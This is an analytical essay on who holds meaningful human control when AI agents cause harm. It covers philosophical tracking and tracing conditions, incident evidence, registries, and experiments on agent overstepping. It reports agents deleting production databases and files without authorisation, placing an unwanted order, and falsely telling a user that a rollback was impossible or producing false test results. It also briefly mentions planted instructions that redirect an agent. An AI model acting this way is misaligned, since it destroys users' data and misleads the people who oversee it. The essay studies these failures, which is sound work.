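# Judging who held meaningful control when an AI agent went wrong

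## What meaningful human control requires

Since 2025, AI agents working for real users and companies have deleted live databases, spent money without permission and entered computer systems without authorization. No person directly took these actions, so the question of who did them has no quick answer. Arms-control campaigners and philosophers developed the concept of meaningful human control for acts of this sort. It means the kind of human control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. People can switch a system on, instruct it and pay for it without having that kind of control.

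### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. Given a goal, an agent breaks it into steps, carries one out, and uses the result to choose the next. A single instruction to repair a login page may lead to dozens of actions, most of which the user never looks at.

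Several parties are involved in any such action. The model developer trains the language model. The provider builds an agent product around the model and sells it. The deployer puts the product into use, for example by connecting it to a company's servers, and the user gives it the task. One party may fill several roles. A programmer who subscribes to a coding agent and runs it on her own website is both deployer and user, and a company that runs its own agent on its own model can be all four. The chain of people is wider than these roles and includes everyone who built, supplied, set up, instructed or supervised the agent in a given case, even an administrator who issued a password two years earlier and forgot about it.

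Some terms from software work recur in the cases:

- Production is the live system that customers depend on.
- Staging is a copy of that system on which developers test changes.
- An access token is a digital key that lets whoever holds it, person or program, give commands to a service.
- A backup is a spare copy of data, which helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the original.
- A rollback returns a system to an earlier state.
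- An approval prompt is a pause in which the agent asks a person to permit its next action.

### From weapons to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The Turkish news outlet Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval, so its operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 criticised the UK government's promise that weapons would always remain under human control. It argued that humans would set some parameters for any weapon anyone envisages, and that this is clearly not enough. The group asked for meaningful control over each individual attack and listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate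 information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, pointed out in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the human was to control a weapon system, its critical functions or a single strike. With AI agents, it is similarly unclear whether the human is to control the product, the working session or a single command. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition. States have not settled the matter either. In November 2026 they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop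 an instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate*, 2026).

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by observing that a human "in the loop" does not necessarily have control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but decides nothing. A user who clicks through approval prompts all day can be in much the same position.

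For a better notion of control they turned to the philosophy of free will, in particular John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it meets two demands. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and lead her to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help but cannot make himself go out does not meet this demand. Second, the mechanism must be her own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for it, and she must hold both beliefs on proper evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin afterwards, because she chose that method.

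Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply the same two demands to the whole arrangement of people, software and interfaces. This extension depends on a compatibilist view of responsibility, on which a person can be responsible for an act even though it has ordinary causes. On such a view, handing a decision to a machine does not by itself remove human responsibility. A reader who thinks that delegation to a machine always removes it will reject the theory at this step, before considering any particular case.

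### Tracking

The demand for responsiveness to reasons becomes the condition of tracking, which draws on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick held that a true and justified belief is not enough for knowledge. The belief must also vary with the facts, so that the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. Rain stops play, the broadcaster puts on last year's final between the same two men, and she comes back in time to see Federer serve for the match. She switches off, sure that he has won, and later that day he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

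Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's behavior to covary in this way with both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. Their first necessary condition is that the system respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many models, programs and devices lie between a person and the final effect. Read literally, this condition excludes a system that responds to the right reasons if nobody can show that it does.

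Their clearest illustration is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got new photographs right. It turned out to respond to snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. To track the animals it would have to meet three requirements:

1. When somebody shows it a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If somebody showed it a husky, in snow or on grass or anywhere else, it would not answer "wolf".
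3. If somebody showed it a wolf in any of those settings, it would answer "wolf".

The classifier met the first on the pictures it had, but would have failed the second when shown a husky in a snowdrift. Anyone who judges an agent by its record can make the same mistake, because months of good behaviour can have different explanations. An agent that has never deleted a customer's data may be responding to its owner's wish to keep them, or it may never have had a task in which deletion looked like the shortest route.

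Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work by probabilities, as language models do, and accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for reliability, higher in healthcare than in a shop. They also don't require the system to have any general capacity for moral understanding. But tracking does depend on what the humans know. They describe a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel perfectly well for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

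### Tracing

A driver who is too drunk to control her car when it hits someone is still responsible, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Philosophers say that her responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If somebody slipped a drug into her tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

With autonomous systems, many people make the earlier choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he should in an emergency. If he skips the check and the system later prevents him from acting, the outcome traces back to him. But he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for what he can't check himself, and if they failed at their part, the responsibility may lie with them. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's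 check impossible or unduly hard. Deployers of AI agents depend on providers in a similar way, since a deployer can hardly find out alone which commands an agent will run without being asked.

The second necessary condition is that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may bring about. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge them for those effects, given their role. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both requirements, and the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which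 nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The example doesn't quite fit the condition it illustrates. The programmers "do not feel responsible", but the condition requires only that they be in a position to see that others might blame them, and they surely were. Elsewhere, too, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write as if commanders must actually perceive the weapon's acts as their own. This stricter reading makes sense for people designing a system, because someone who feels no ownership will not take steps to prevent harm. The condition's weaker wording seems fairer for judging a mishap afterwards, because under the stricter reading a person could escape responsibility by never having thought about the matter.

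### Reasons near the act and reasons far from it

Tracking concerns reasons, and one person can have several reasons for the same act. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort them by how closely they bear on what a system does. Proximal reasons are simple and close to a single action, such as the intention to brake now or to steer right. Distal reasons are the broader plans and values behind the action, such as the plan to get home safely. Social norms and the law are more distal than a driver's own plans. The scale is relative. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal reason, even though the vehicle turns some fourteen minutes later.

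Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the Tesla Model S that crashed in 2016 while its "autopilot" was on. The sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. Tesla's defence was that he had not been watching the road, despite several warnings. The car did well by the standard of proximal reasons, because it slowed when a driver braked, turned when he steered and gave back control when he touched the wheel. But this driver wanted both to leave the driving to the car and to arrive alive, and by the time he had stopped paying attention these aims were in conflict. Tesla had not designed the car to detect that conflict, though it could have designed it to slow down and stop in the emergency lane once the driver no longer reacted. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control, and that better automation may sometimes give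 people more control. They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

An agent can fail in the same lopsided way. "Do not run this command" is a proximal reason and "keep the customers' data safe" is a distal one, and an agent may obey the first exactly while destroying the data with a different command. Baum and colleagues describe a slower version of this failure. In their invented example, an agent manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. Each meeting it declines is one she could reasonably decline, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. No single refusal shows the problem, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, since students tend to write at short notice, and she cares a great deal about supervising them.

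They trace the difficulty to how people delegate. A human subordinate picks up an employer's distal reasons through training and conversation, but an agent can't reliably learn them that way, so somebody has to write them down in advance. This may overstate the difference a little, since a language model's training text contains plenty about why customer data matter. But that text doesn't include facts specific to the company, such as which of its two databases is live.

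### Two things the theory does not settle

A person can have meaningful control over a bad outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she understands both what it does and what others will think of her. The case meets both conditions for meaningful control, which is why she is culpable. Likewise, someone who sends an agent into a stranger's computer system, knowing that it will break in, has meaningful control over the break-in.

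The theory also does not settle whose reasons count, because the tracking condition requires only that they be human and relevant. A system can disregard its operator and remain under meaningful human control because it responds to its designers or to legislators. Two people who accept the whole theory can still disagree about a case because they disagree about which reasons were relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a man on his way home who wants to drive past the scene of an accident, but his car overrides him, pulls over and compels him to help. They do not recommend such a car, but the example shows that the distal reason a system follows need not be the driver's.

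Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to narrow the choice by arguing that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really do count for or against an act, whether or not they moved the people involved. He saw that if such reasons are the same for everybody, as many consequentialists hold, then a system's tracking them cannot show who controls it. Baum and colleagues answer that roles attach reasons to particular people. A duty of confidentiality, for example, binds a researcher as a member of her institution. They accept that this limits the account to cases with such a role-holder. The limit matters little for agents at work, because deployers have duties to customers and providers have duties to buyers. The owner of a system that an agent enters uninvited is harder to place. Her wish to keep strangers out plainly bears on the act,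 but she has no role in the chain of people, so the account has to include her wish through the law or through the duties of those in the chain.

Applied to a single mishap, the two conditions come down to four questions, the first pair about tracking and the second about tracing:

1. Whose reasons bore on the act?
2. Which of those reasons did the agent follow?
3. Who knew, or could have known, what the agent could do?
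4. Could that same person see that others would hold them to account?

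## Reconstructing what the agent did

Answering any of the four questions requires facts about the incident, but people often start arguing about blame before anyone has established them. News of an agent's failure tends to begin with a post by the person it harmed, written within a day or two of the loss and quoting the agent's apology. The provider issues a statement and newspapers repeat both, so anyone who judges the case at that stage is relying on the post's account of what happened.

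### Five facts to establish

An investigator needs to know:

1. the instructions in force when the agent acted;
2. the access it had;
3. the action itself;
4. what people saw, and when;
5. how anyone limited the damage.

An agent may no longer have every instruction it was given. A language model works from a limited span of text, its context, and in a long session the agent's software may summarise or drop the earlier parts. A user can truthfully say she forbade any change to the database, even though her instruction had left the context hours before the agent made one. The system failed to respond to her reason whether or not the instruction was still in context. But if the software discarded it, the provider's engineers need to account for the loss.

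Access means what the agent's accounts and tokens allowed, regardless of what anyone intended. A token made for one job may work for many others. The action is the exact command, its time and the account that issued it.

What people saw includes approval prompts, warnings, progress messages and anything false that the agent displayed. The Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 also showed him a false message that a rollback was impossible, and a user who believes that may not try one. A successful recovery reduces the damage but doesn't affect whether the agent responded to the right reasons.

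Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, distinguish reconstructing an event, which means finding out what happened, from reconstructing a state, which means finding out what the system consisted of at the time. The state includes the active instructions, the model and its settings, the tools and accounts the system could use, and the approvals people had given. They argue that losses through AI systems call for reconstructing the state, because it changes as the system works. Researchers who replay an incident also need the state, since a replay with different instructions or a different model tests a different system.

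### Where the facts come from

| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed party's posts | Wording of the instructions, what appeared on screen, extent of the harm | What the agent's tokens allowed, mistakes in the set-up |
| Provider's statement | How the product works by default, what the provider changed afterwards | Whether the provider already knew of the weakness |
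| Platform records | Commands, times, the account that issued them | Who or what was using that account, what anyone understood |
| Press reports | Who made which claim and when, who declined to comment | Technical causes that the reporter has not checked |

The harmed party usually has the best copy of the conversation, but he is often a poor guide to how the agent was set up, because he made those choices himself and may be blamed for them. Providers know their own defaults, but admitting that they had seen the problem before could cost them money, so their silence about it proves little. Platform records, the logs that servers, databases and cloud services write automatically, are the best evidence of what the agent did, but outsiders seldom see them. They can also mislead, because an agent may work through an employee's own login, and the log then shows the employee's name beside the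 agent's command.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events. For 390 of them, the public sources gave no information on whether any safeguard had held or failed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. So an outsider will often know what an agent did but not what else it could have done or what should have stopped it.

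### An insurer's standard of proof

Insurers pay for losses that somebody can prove, so they care about the quality of this evidence. Leung and colleagues built the CER framework for them. It scores a loss from 0 to 3 on each of three counts. C, for control boundary, measures whether technical limits kept the system within its permitted range. E, for evidence reconstruction, measures how well the surviving records prove what the system did. R, for insurance response, measures whether a policy covers the loss.

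On the evidence scale, 0 means that nobody can reliably reconstruct the incident, and 1 that some logs exist but are incomplete or unconnected. A case earns 2 if the organisation kept its records and matched them across the AI system, the accounts, the tools and the business. The top score requires "claim-grade" evidence, from which an independent reviewer could establish what happened without relying on the insured party's memory or narrative. The records must answer five questions:

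- What state was the system in?
- What inputs and context shaped its behaviour?
- What controls and permissions applied?
- What did it do?
- How did that cause the loss?

The evidence is inadequate if it leaves even one question unanswered, but it doesn't have to allow a perfect replay of the incident. Leung and colleagues list seven families of records that serve the purpose: instructions, inputs, the model and its vendor, tools and identities, human approvals, the resulting actions, and the loss itself.

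The Replit case scores C0, E2 and R1. The agent could reach production data despite the instruction to leave it alone, and the framework gives no credit for a rule that exists only as an instruction. The scores are the same for PocketOS, a car-rental software company that lost its production database to a coding agent in April 2026.

The E2 score looks generous. Leung and colleagues worked from public accounts, which they say "suggest" that platform records were available. But their scale requires records that somebody has kept and matched up, and their rule is to give the lower score when the evidence does not support the higher one. By that rule, a case that outsiders know from posts and press reports seems closer to a 1. The 2 makes more sense as a guess at the records Replit could produce if an insurer asked.

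A low evidence score does not prevent a finding of responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. Leung and colleagues score the evidence at 1, because the customer had kept proof of the chatbot's answer, but the published decision does not show that the airline produced any record of the prompt, the model or the policy text behind it. The tribunal held the airline liable and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars in all, without needing to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. Judging the tracking condition takes more evidence, because it concerns the reasons to which the system responded.

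Much of the best evidence is held by companies that have no duty to hand it over. A deployer can keep its own requests, the replies and a trace of the agent's tool use, but the model developer holds the details of the model's version and internal safety filters. Leung and colleagues therefore lower the deployer's control score if its contract does not oblige suppliers to keep such records and produce them on request. But European data-protection law restricts the keeping of logs full of personal data. Once good scores bring cheaper insurance, firms will also have a motive to selectively keep records that make them look good, and Leung and colleagues admit that their framework cannot remove this problem by itself.

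The framework also has a gap in tracing. Its list of human records includes approvals, overrides and formal acceptance of risk, but not what the provider told the deployer about the product or which warnings anybody had read. Nobody can judge who understood the agent without this information, though an insurer can perhaps settle a claim without it.

### The agent's explanation of itself

After a loss, the user often asks the agent why it did what it did, and its answer, or self-account, can read like a confession. PC Gamer quoted the PocketOS agent's "I violated every principle I was given" in the headline of *Here we go again*. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked".

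A language model generates an account of its own actions the same way it generates any other reply, from the text in its context. That text includes the session so far and the user's question, which is likely to be accusatory if the agent has deleted something. An apology with a reason is a natural continuation, whether or not the reason is true. Researchers do not yet know how much access models have to their own earlier processing, beyond the text it left behind, so an investigator cannot assume that the model in question had any.

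An agent's confession carries less weight than a person's because the agent has nothing to lose by admitting the act, and what serves as its memory is largely a transcript that the investigator can also read. One check is to copy the session, ask several copies in different words why the agent acted as it did, and compare the answers. If one copy reports panic and another a misread file name, neither answer is a reliable explanation. Agreement would be only weak support, since the same transcript may lead each copy to the same story.

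Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, argue that phrases such as "I panicked" mislead developers into believing the system has human understanding and then trusting it with too much control. They did not test this claim on users. Such phrases also cause a problem when people assign responsibility. "I panicked" places the cause inside the agent, but Navneet and Chandra's list of causes in the Replit case includes excessive permissions and a development tool with direct access to production, both of which people set up.

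Navneet and Chandra go further and doubt the logs. Since the Replit agent produced false test results, they argue, logged output may not show what the system really did, and investigators need audit trails that nobody can alter or that a third party keeps. They are right about logs that consist of the agent's own messages, but a log that the database server writes when a command arrives is much less of a worry, because the agent's text does not determine what goes into it. Leung and colleagues make the same distinction. Where an agent has invented data or misreported whether a rollback would work, they say, the reconstruction must rest on logs, the state of the database and the backups.

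An agent's own account of what it did can still suggest things to check, such as the file where it found a token. If the agent quotes a rule word for word without having just read it in a file or in the user's question, the rule was probably still in its context, which helps establish which instructions were in force. The account also belongs in the timeline because people saw it and may have acted on it. But it cannot establish a motive, since an agent that writes "I violated every principle" may not have weighed those principles when it issued the command.

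Notes that an agent writes before it acts are better evidence than explanations it gives afterward. The model generates its next command from a context that includes those notes, so they could have influenced the command, though they may omit what mattered.

### What the public registries count

The AI Incident Database groups public reports by the event they describe. *Incident 1028* concerns a grocery order that OpenAI's Operator agent placed without its user's consent in February 2025. The entry rests on a single *Washington Post* article. Its standard sentence lists OpenAI, the delivery company Instacart and Operator itself among those that allegedly "developed and deployed" the system. Software assigned the risk labels, one of which gives "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause. A reader who treats that label as a finding assumes an answer about who held control without investigating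 the question. The number of reports in an entry mostly reflects press interest. For example, the entry for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, has 28.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that clusters news stories and includes hazards as well as incidents. Its PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated and a request not to report the information as the OECD's official view. The entry's explanation of why the event qualifies refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database, which is again a judgment about the cause. Kumar and colleagues describe two more collections. AIAAIC lists controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker puts new labels on the AI Incident Database's records, so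 a case that appears in both the tracker and the database has been found only once.

Kumar and colleagues made their own registry because these collections do not consistently record how an agent came to cause harm. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a link and a verbatim quotation. The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, in which somebody showed that harm was possible. The Replit deletion counts as realised. A 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer, even though the paper about it called it a "real-world" exploit.

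| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 records, or 38 per cent, involve realised harm. That share depends mainly on how many security researchers publish their findings, so it is a poor measure of the danger of using an agent. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, the share is 24 per cent. It rises to 31 per cent without the 75 records from one independent research site, none of which involve realised harm.

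It would be a worse mistake to treat the registry's figures on autonomy as a strong argument for approval prompts. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of records for systems that ask for approval and in 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. But nearly all the records in the approval group come from researchers looking for weaknesses, and only two come from real attacks or accidents. Kumar and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about autonomy from the comparison. They have no count of how many agents of either kind were running, and successful safeguards seldom make the news.

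Only a small part of the registry resembles the deletions and unwanted purchases that raise the question of control most sharply. In 38 records, a generative system acted and caused trouble without an attacker, and 34 of these involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and the second reviewer checked the first reviewer's labels, so nobody has measured whether two people would code the cases alike. They disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents. They also note that a quotation shows that a source made a claim, but not that every detail of it is true.

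### The missing television season

A case from October 2026 shows how thin the evidence can be. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show that the production company Mastiff makes for the Swedish broadcaster TV4. According to the report, Mastiff had let the agent into the server holding the finished edit, and the season could not be recovered. Örn (2026) summarised the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* for the Swedish news service Omni at 11.11 on 14 October. By then, TV4 had confirmed a "technical breakdown" and said that it knew nothing about AI.

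TV4's position hardened during the day. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. She added that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* noted that TV4's own news desk had already repeated the AI story.

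Headlines then disagreed about what had happened. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) was phrased as a question. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* stated in its opening lines that an agent had deleted the work, and gave TV4's finding of human error further down. Two days after the denial, Infostart's Hungarian headline, *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026), still presented the deletion by AI as fact. Infostart credited another Hungarian site, which had relied on the English-language outlet CyberNews. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) went too far the other way, since its headline was based on TV4's denial. The claim about the agent goes back to Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, so it counts once as evidence,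 however many outlets repeated it.

TV4 has confirmed that the edited season is gone, that the raw footage survives and that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. The evidence on the agent's part in the loss consists of claims by one newspaper's anonymous sources and a denial from TV4, which did not run the server. Infostart describes the sources as Mastiff employees, who could have known first-hand what happened. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. Reports also differ on how firm the denial was, and in Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Lindqvist stops short of ruling AI out.

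Both accounts could be partly true. If an employee ran an AI tool under her own login, the server's log would show her name, and an investigator might honestly report human error. That is conjecture, and the published facts fit equally well with a person deleting the wrong folder. Mastiff's log of the deletion and a record of who or what was using the account would probably show which happened.

Until then, outsiders cannot apply the four questions to the case, because they don't know whether there was an agent, what instructions it had or what it could reach. But if TV4 is right that the backup failed, somebody at Mastiff owes an explanation for that, whether a person or a program issued the command.

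## Testing whose reasons the agent followed

Records show what an agent did, but tracking also depends on what it would have done if somebody's reasons had been different. To find that out, an investigator has to run the task again with one reason changed, or look for a similar published experiment.

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to tidy a shared folder of several hundred files. Some of them are scanned contracts labeled "protected", and her instructions forbid deleting anything with that label. When the agent finishes, some of the contracts are gone.

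### The test, step by step

The first step is to list the people whose reasons were relevant to the deletion. The manager wanted a folder where people could find things, and she wanted to keep the contracts. An accountant needs the contracts for an audit, though he has never used the agent. Tax law may oblige the company to keep them. The provider wrote standing instructions for its product, perhaps including one to finish tasks without stopping to ask questions. If a stranger planted a document in the folder with instructions for any agent to empty the folder, he belongs on the list too, because the agent may have acted on his wishes.

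People tend to leave out the distal reasons. Baum and colleagues point out that roles give people reasons before they have written any down, so going through each person's role is one way to find the missing ones. The manager is in charge of records, so she has a reason to keep the contracts even if she wasn't thinking of them when she typed the request.

The test for each reason on the list is whether the agent would have acted differently had that reason been different. A fair rerun changes only that reason and keeps the rest of the session the same. The test also has to work in both directions. If the manager tells the agent that the contracts are now in the archive and the copies here should go, the agent should delete them. An agent that never deletes anything would keep every contract safe, but it would also keep them when she wanted them gone, so its good record would not come from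 following her reasons.

Taking the rule out of the instructions changes what the manager wrote but not what she wants, so a rerun without the rule measures how the agent responds to an instruction. To see whether it responds to the reason behind the instruction, investigators must leave the rule out of both versions and change the circumstances. For example, the folder could hold the only copies of the contracts in one version, and spare copies of contracts that are plainly safe elsewhere in the other.

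Then classify the failure. Four kinds cover most cases.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Rerun that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction never reached the agent | The rule is missing from the context at the time of the act | With the rule restored, the deletions stop |
| The instruction arrived and did not govern | The rule is in the context, and the agent deleted the files anyway | Deletions are about as common with the rule as without it |
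| The agent misread the facts | Its notes or commands treat the files as something they are not | With the fact corrected and the rule unchanged, the deletions stop |
| The agent followed someone else's reasons | Another text in the context, such as a provider's default or a planted message, calls for the act | Without that text, the deletions stop |

The kinds are less separate than they look in the table. Suppose the agent took "protected" to mean "locked with a password" and deleted the contracts that had no password. The rule was in the context and shaped what the agent did, but the agent misunderstood the label. The deletions would stop if someone explained the label, but not if they only repeated the rule.

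Baum and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise at the specification, translation, compliance or inspection stage. The table has no row for inspection because inspection concerns what people do after the agent has acted. If the agent had been deleting contracts every Friday for a month and nobody had looked, a correct classification of the latest deletion would not show that inspection had failed.

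Often nobody can rerun the task, because the provider has replaced the model or the context is gone. The session may still contain some evidence. If the agent followed a rule for two hours and broke it soon after its software shortened the context, that suggests the rule was no longer in the context. This is weaker evidence than a rerun would provide, because other things will also have changed during the session.

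### One deletion and a pattern of deletions

A single mishap can show that an agent acted against someone's reason, but not that the system fails to track that reason. People often infer the second from the first after a well-publicised mishap.

Suppose the company restores the folder and runs the task forty times, twenty with the protection rule and twenty without. The agent deletes contracts in 3 of the runs with the rule and 18 of the runs without it, so the rule greatly reduces deletions but doesn't always prevent them. Someone who saw only one of the three runs in which the agent broke the rule would conclude that it ignores the rule, and someone who saw only one of the two runs in which it kept the contracts without the rule might credit it with good judgment.

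Twenty runs are a small sample, so the investigator should report a range for the deletion rate. For 3 deletions in 20 runs, the standard 95 per cent interval is about 3 to 38 per cent. At the lower rate, 3 or more deletions would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper rate, 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 18 deletions in 20 runs, the interval is about 68 to 99 per cent, which doesn't overlap with the first. If the rule made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about twice in a million attempts, so the agent responds to the rule.

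Whether it responds reliably enough depends on the stakes. Suppose first that deleted files stay in a recycle bin for thirty days and the company can accept a loss in one run out of five. The observed rate of 15 per cent is below that limit, but the interval goes up to 38, so twenty runs are too few to show that the true rate is acceptable. With 45 deletions in 300 runs, the rate would still be 15 per cent, but the interval would end just under the company's limit of 20.

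Now suppose that these are the only copies and the company will accept one loss in a thousand runs. The lower end of the interval, 3 per cent, is thirty times that rate, so twenty runs are enough to show that the agent fails. Showing that an agent meets the standard takes far more runs. An agent that loses contracts once in a thousand runs would get through twenty runs without a loss 98 per cent of the time, and many worse agents would usually do so too. The company would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Few companies will run that many tests for one folder, so the sensible course is to take away the agent's permission to delete. The protection of the contracts then no longer depends on how the agent responds to a sentence.

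### What experiments have found

Researchers have run tests of this sort mostly on coding agents. In the test closest to the folder example, from *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted the runs in which an agent changed something, or read something sensitive, without the user's authorisation. One task is a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the passwords to the production system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five.

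Each task has two versions, identical except that one includes a block of text setting out what the user consents to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired tasks with the block and in 17.1 per cent without it. The significance value that Qu and colleagues report implies that 13 of about 76 tasks went wrong only when the block was missing. Their full set of 500 tasks and some 7,500 runs covered four agent products and six models. In that set, removing the block raised the overstepping rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model that they compared across products.

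The user's interest in keeping the password file is the same in both versions, so the agents responded very well to a stated limit and less well to one that a person would have inferred. Qu and colleagues suspect that when the block is present, an agent merely matches its actions against the text. Either way, a provider that tests its agent on carefully worded instructions will learn little about how it acts for users who write "tidy this up, please". The rates can't be applied to everyday work, because the team included only tasks on which a scripted reckless agent did worse than a scripted cautious one.

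*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, describes a later tool that searches for such failures. The team combined four agent frameworks, meaning the software that wraps a model and gives it tools, with five models, and ran each pair 500 times. Agents overstepped in 19.5 per cent of the 10,000 runs. The framework accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between pairs, the model for 21 per cent and the combination of the two for the rest. One model, GLM-5, overstepped in 8 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and in 57 per cent inside OpenHands, an open-source framework. An investigator who knows only which model was involved therefore knows fairly little about how likely the agent was to overstep.

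The two studies differ on which framework is worst. OpenHands has the lowest rates in *Overeager Coding Agents*, between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent, and the highest in *SNARE*, with an average of 36 per cent. *SNARE* steers its runs towards the scenarios that most often cause trouble and adds pressure such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes". It also counts any file that appears or disappears without a request, including changes that the user would have accepted. Qu and colleagues say that their figures measure how often they could elicit the behaviour, not how often it happens. The studies give good support for the claim that the framework matters, but not for a ranking of products.

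SNARE also varies what the user permits, from an express yes to an express no, which should make it a direct test of tracking. In one password scenario where the user had refused permission, all 14 of the agent–model pairs that ran it overstepped, which suggests that the agents received the instruction but didn't follow it. But in a closely related scenario where the user had given permission, 12 of 12 pairs also overstepped. Either the agents ignored the user's answer, or the scoring penalises something that the task itself invites. The added pressure raises the same doubt, since one of the phrases invites the agent to "clean up anything else", which changes what the user has asked for but not how the agent is scored. When a tracking experiment changes the reasons given to the agent, it also has to change which behaviour counts as correct.

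Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, varied the facts rather than the instructions. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline together with a matched control that lacks only the cause given in the report. In the replication of the Replit incident, an agent has to fix a bug during a ban on changes. In one version the project's tests wipe the live database, and in the control they use a temporary one. Current models destroyed the live data in about half the sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, agents built on five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent of control runs.

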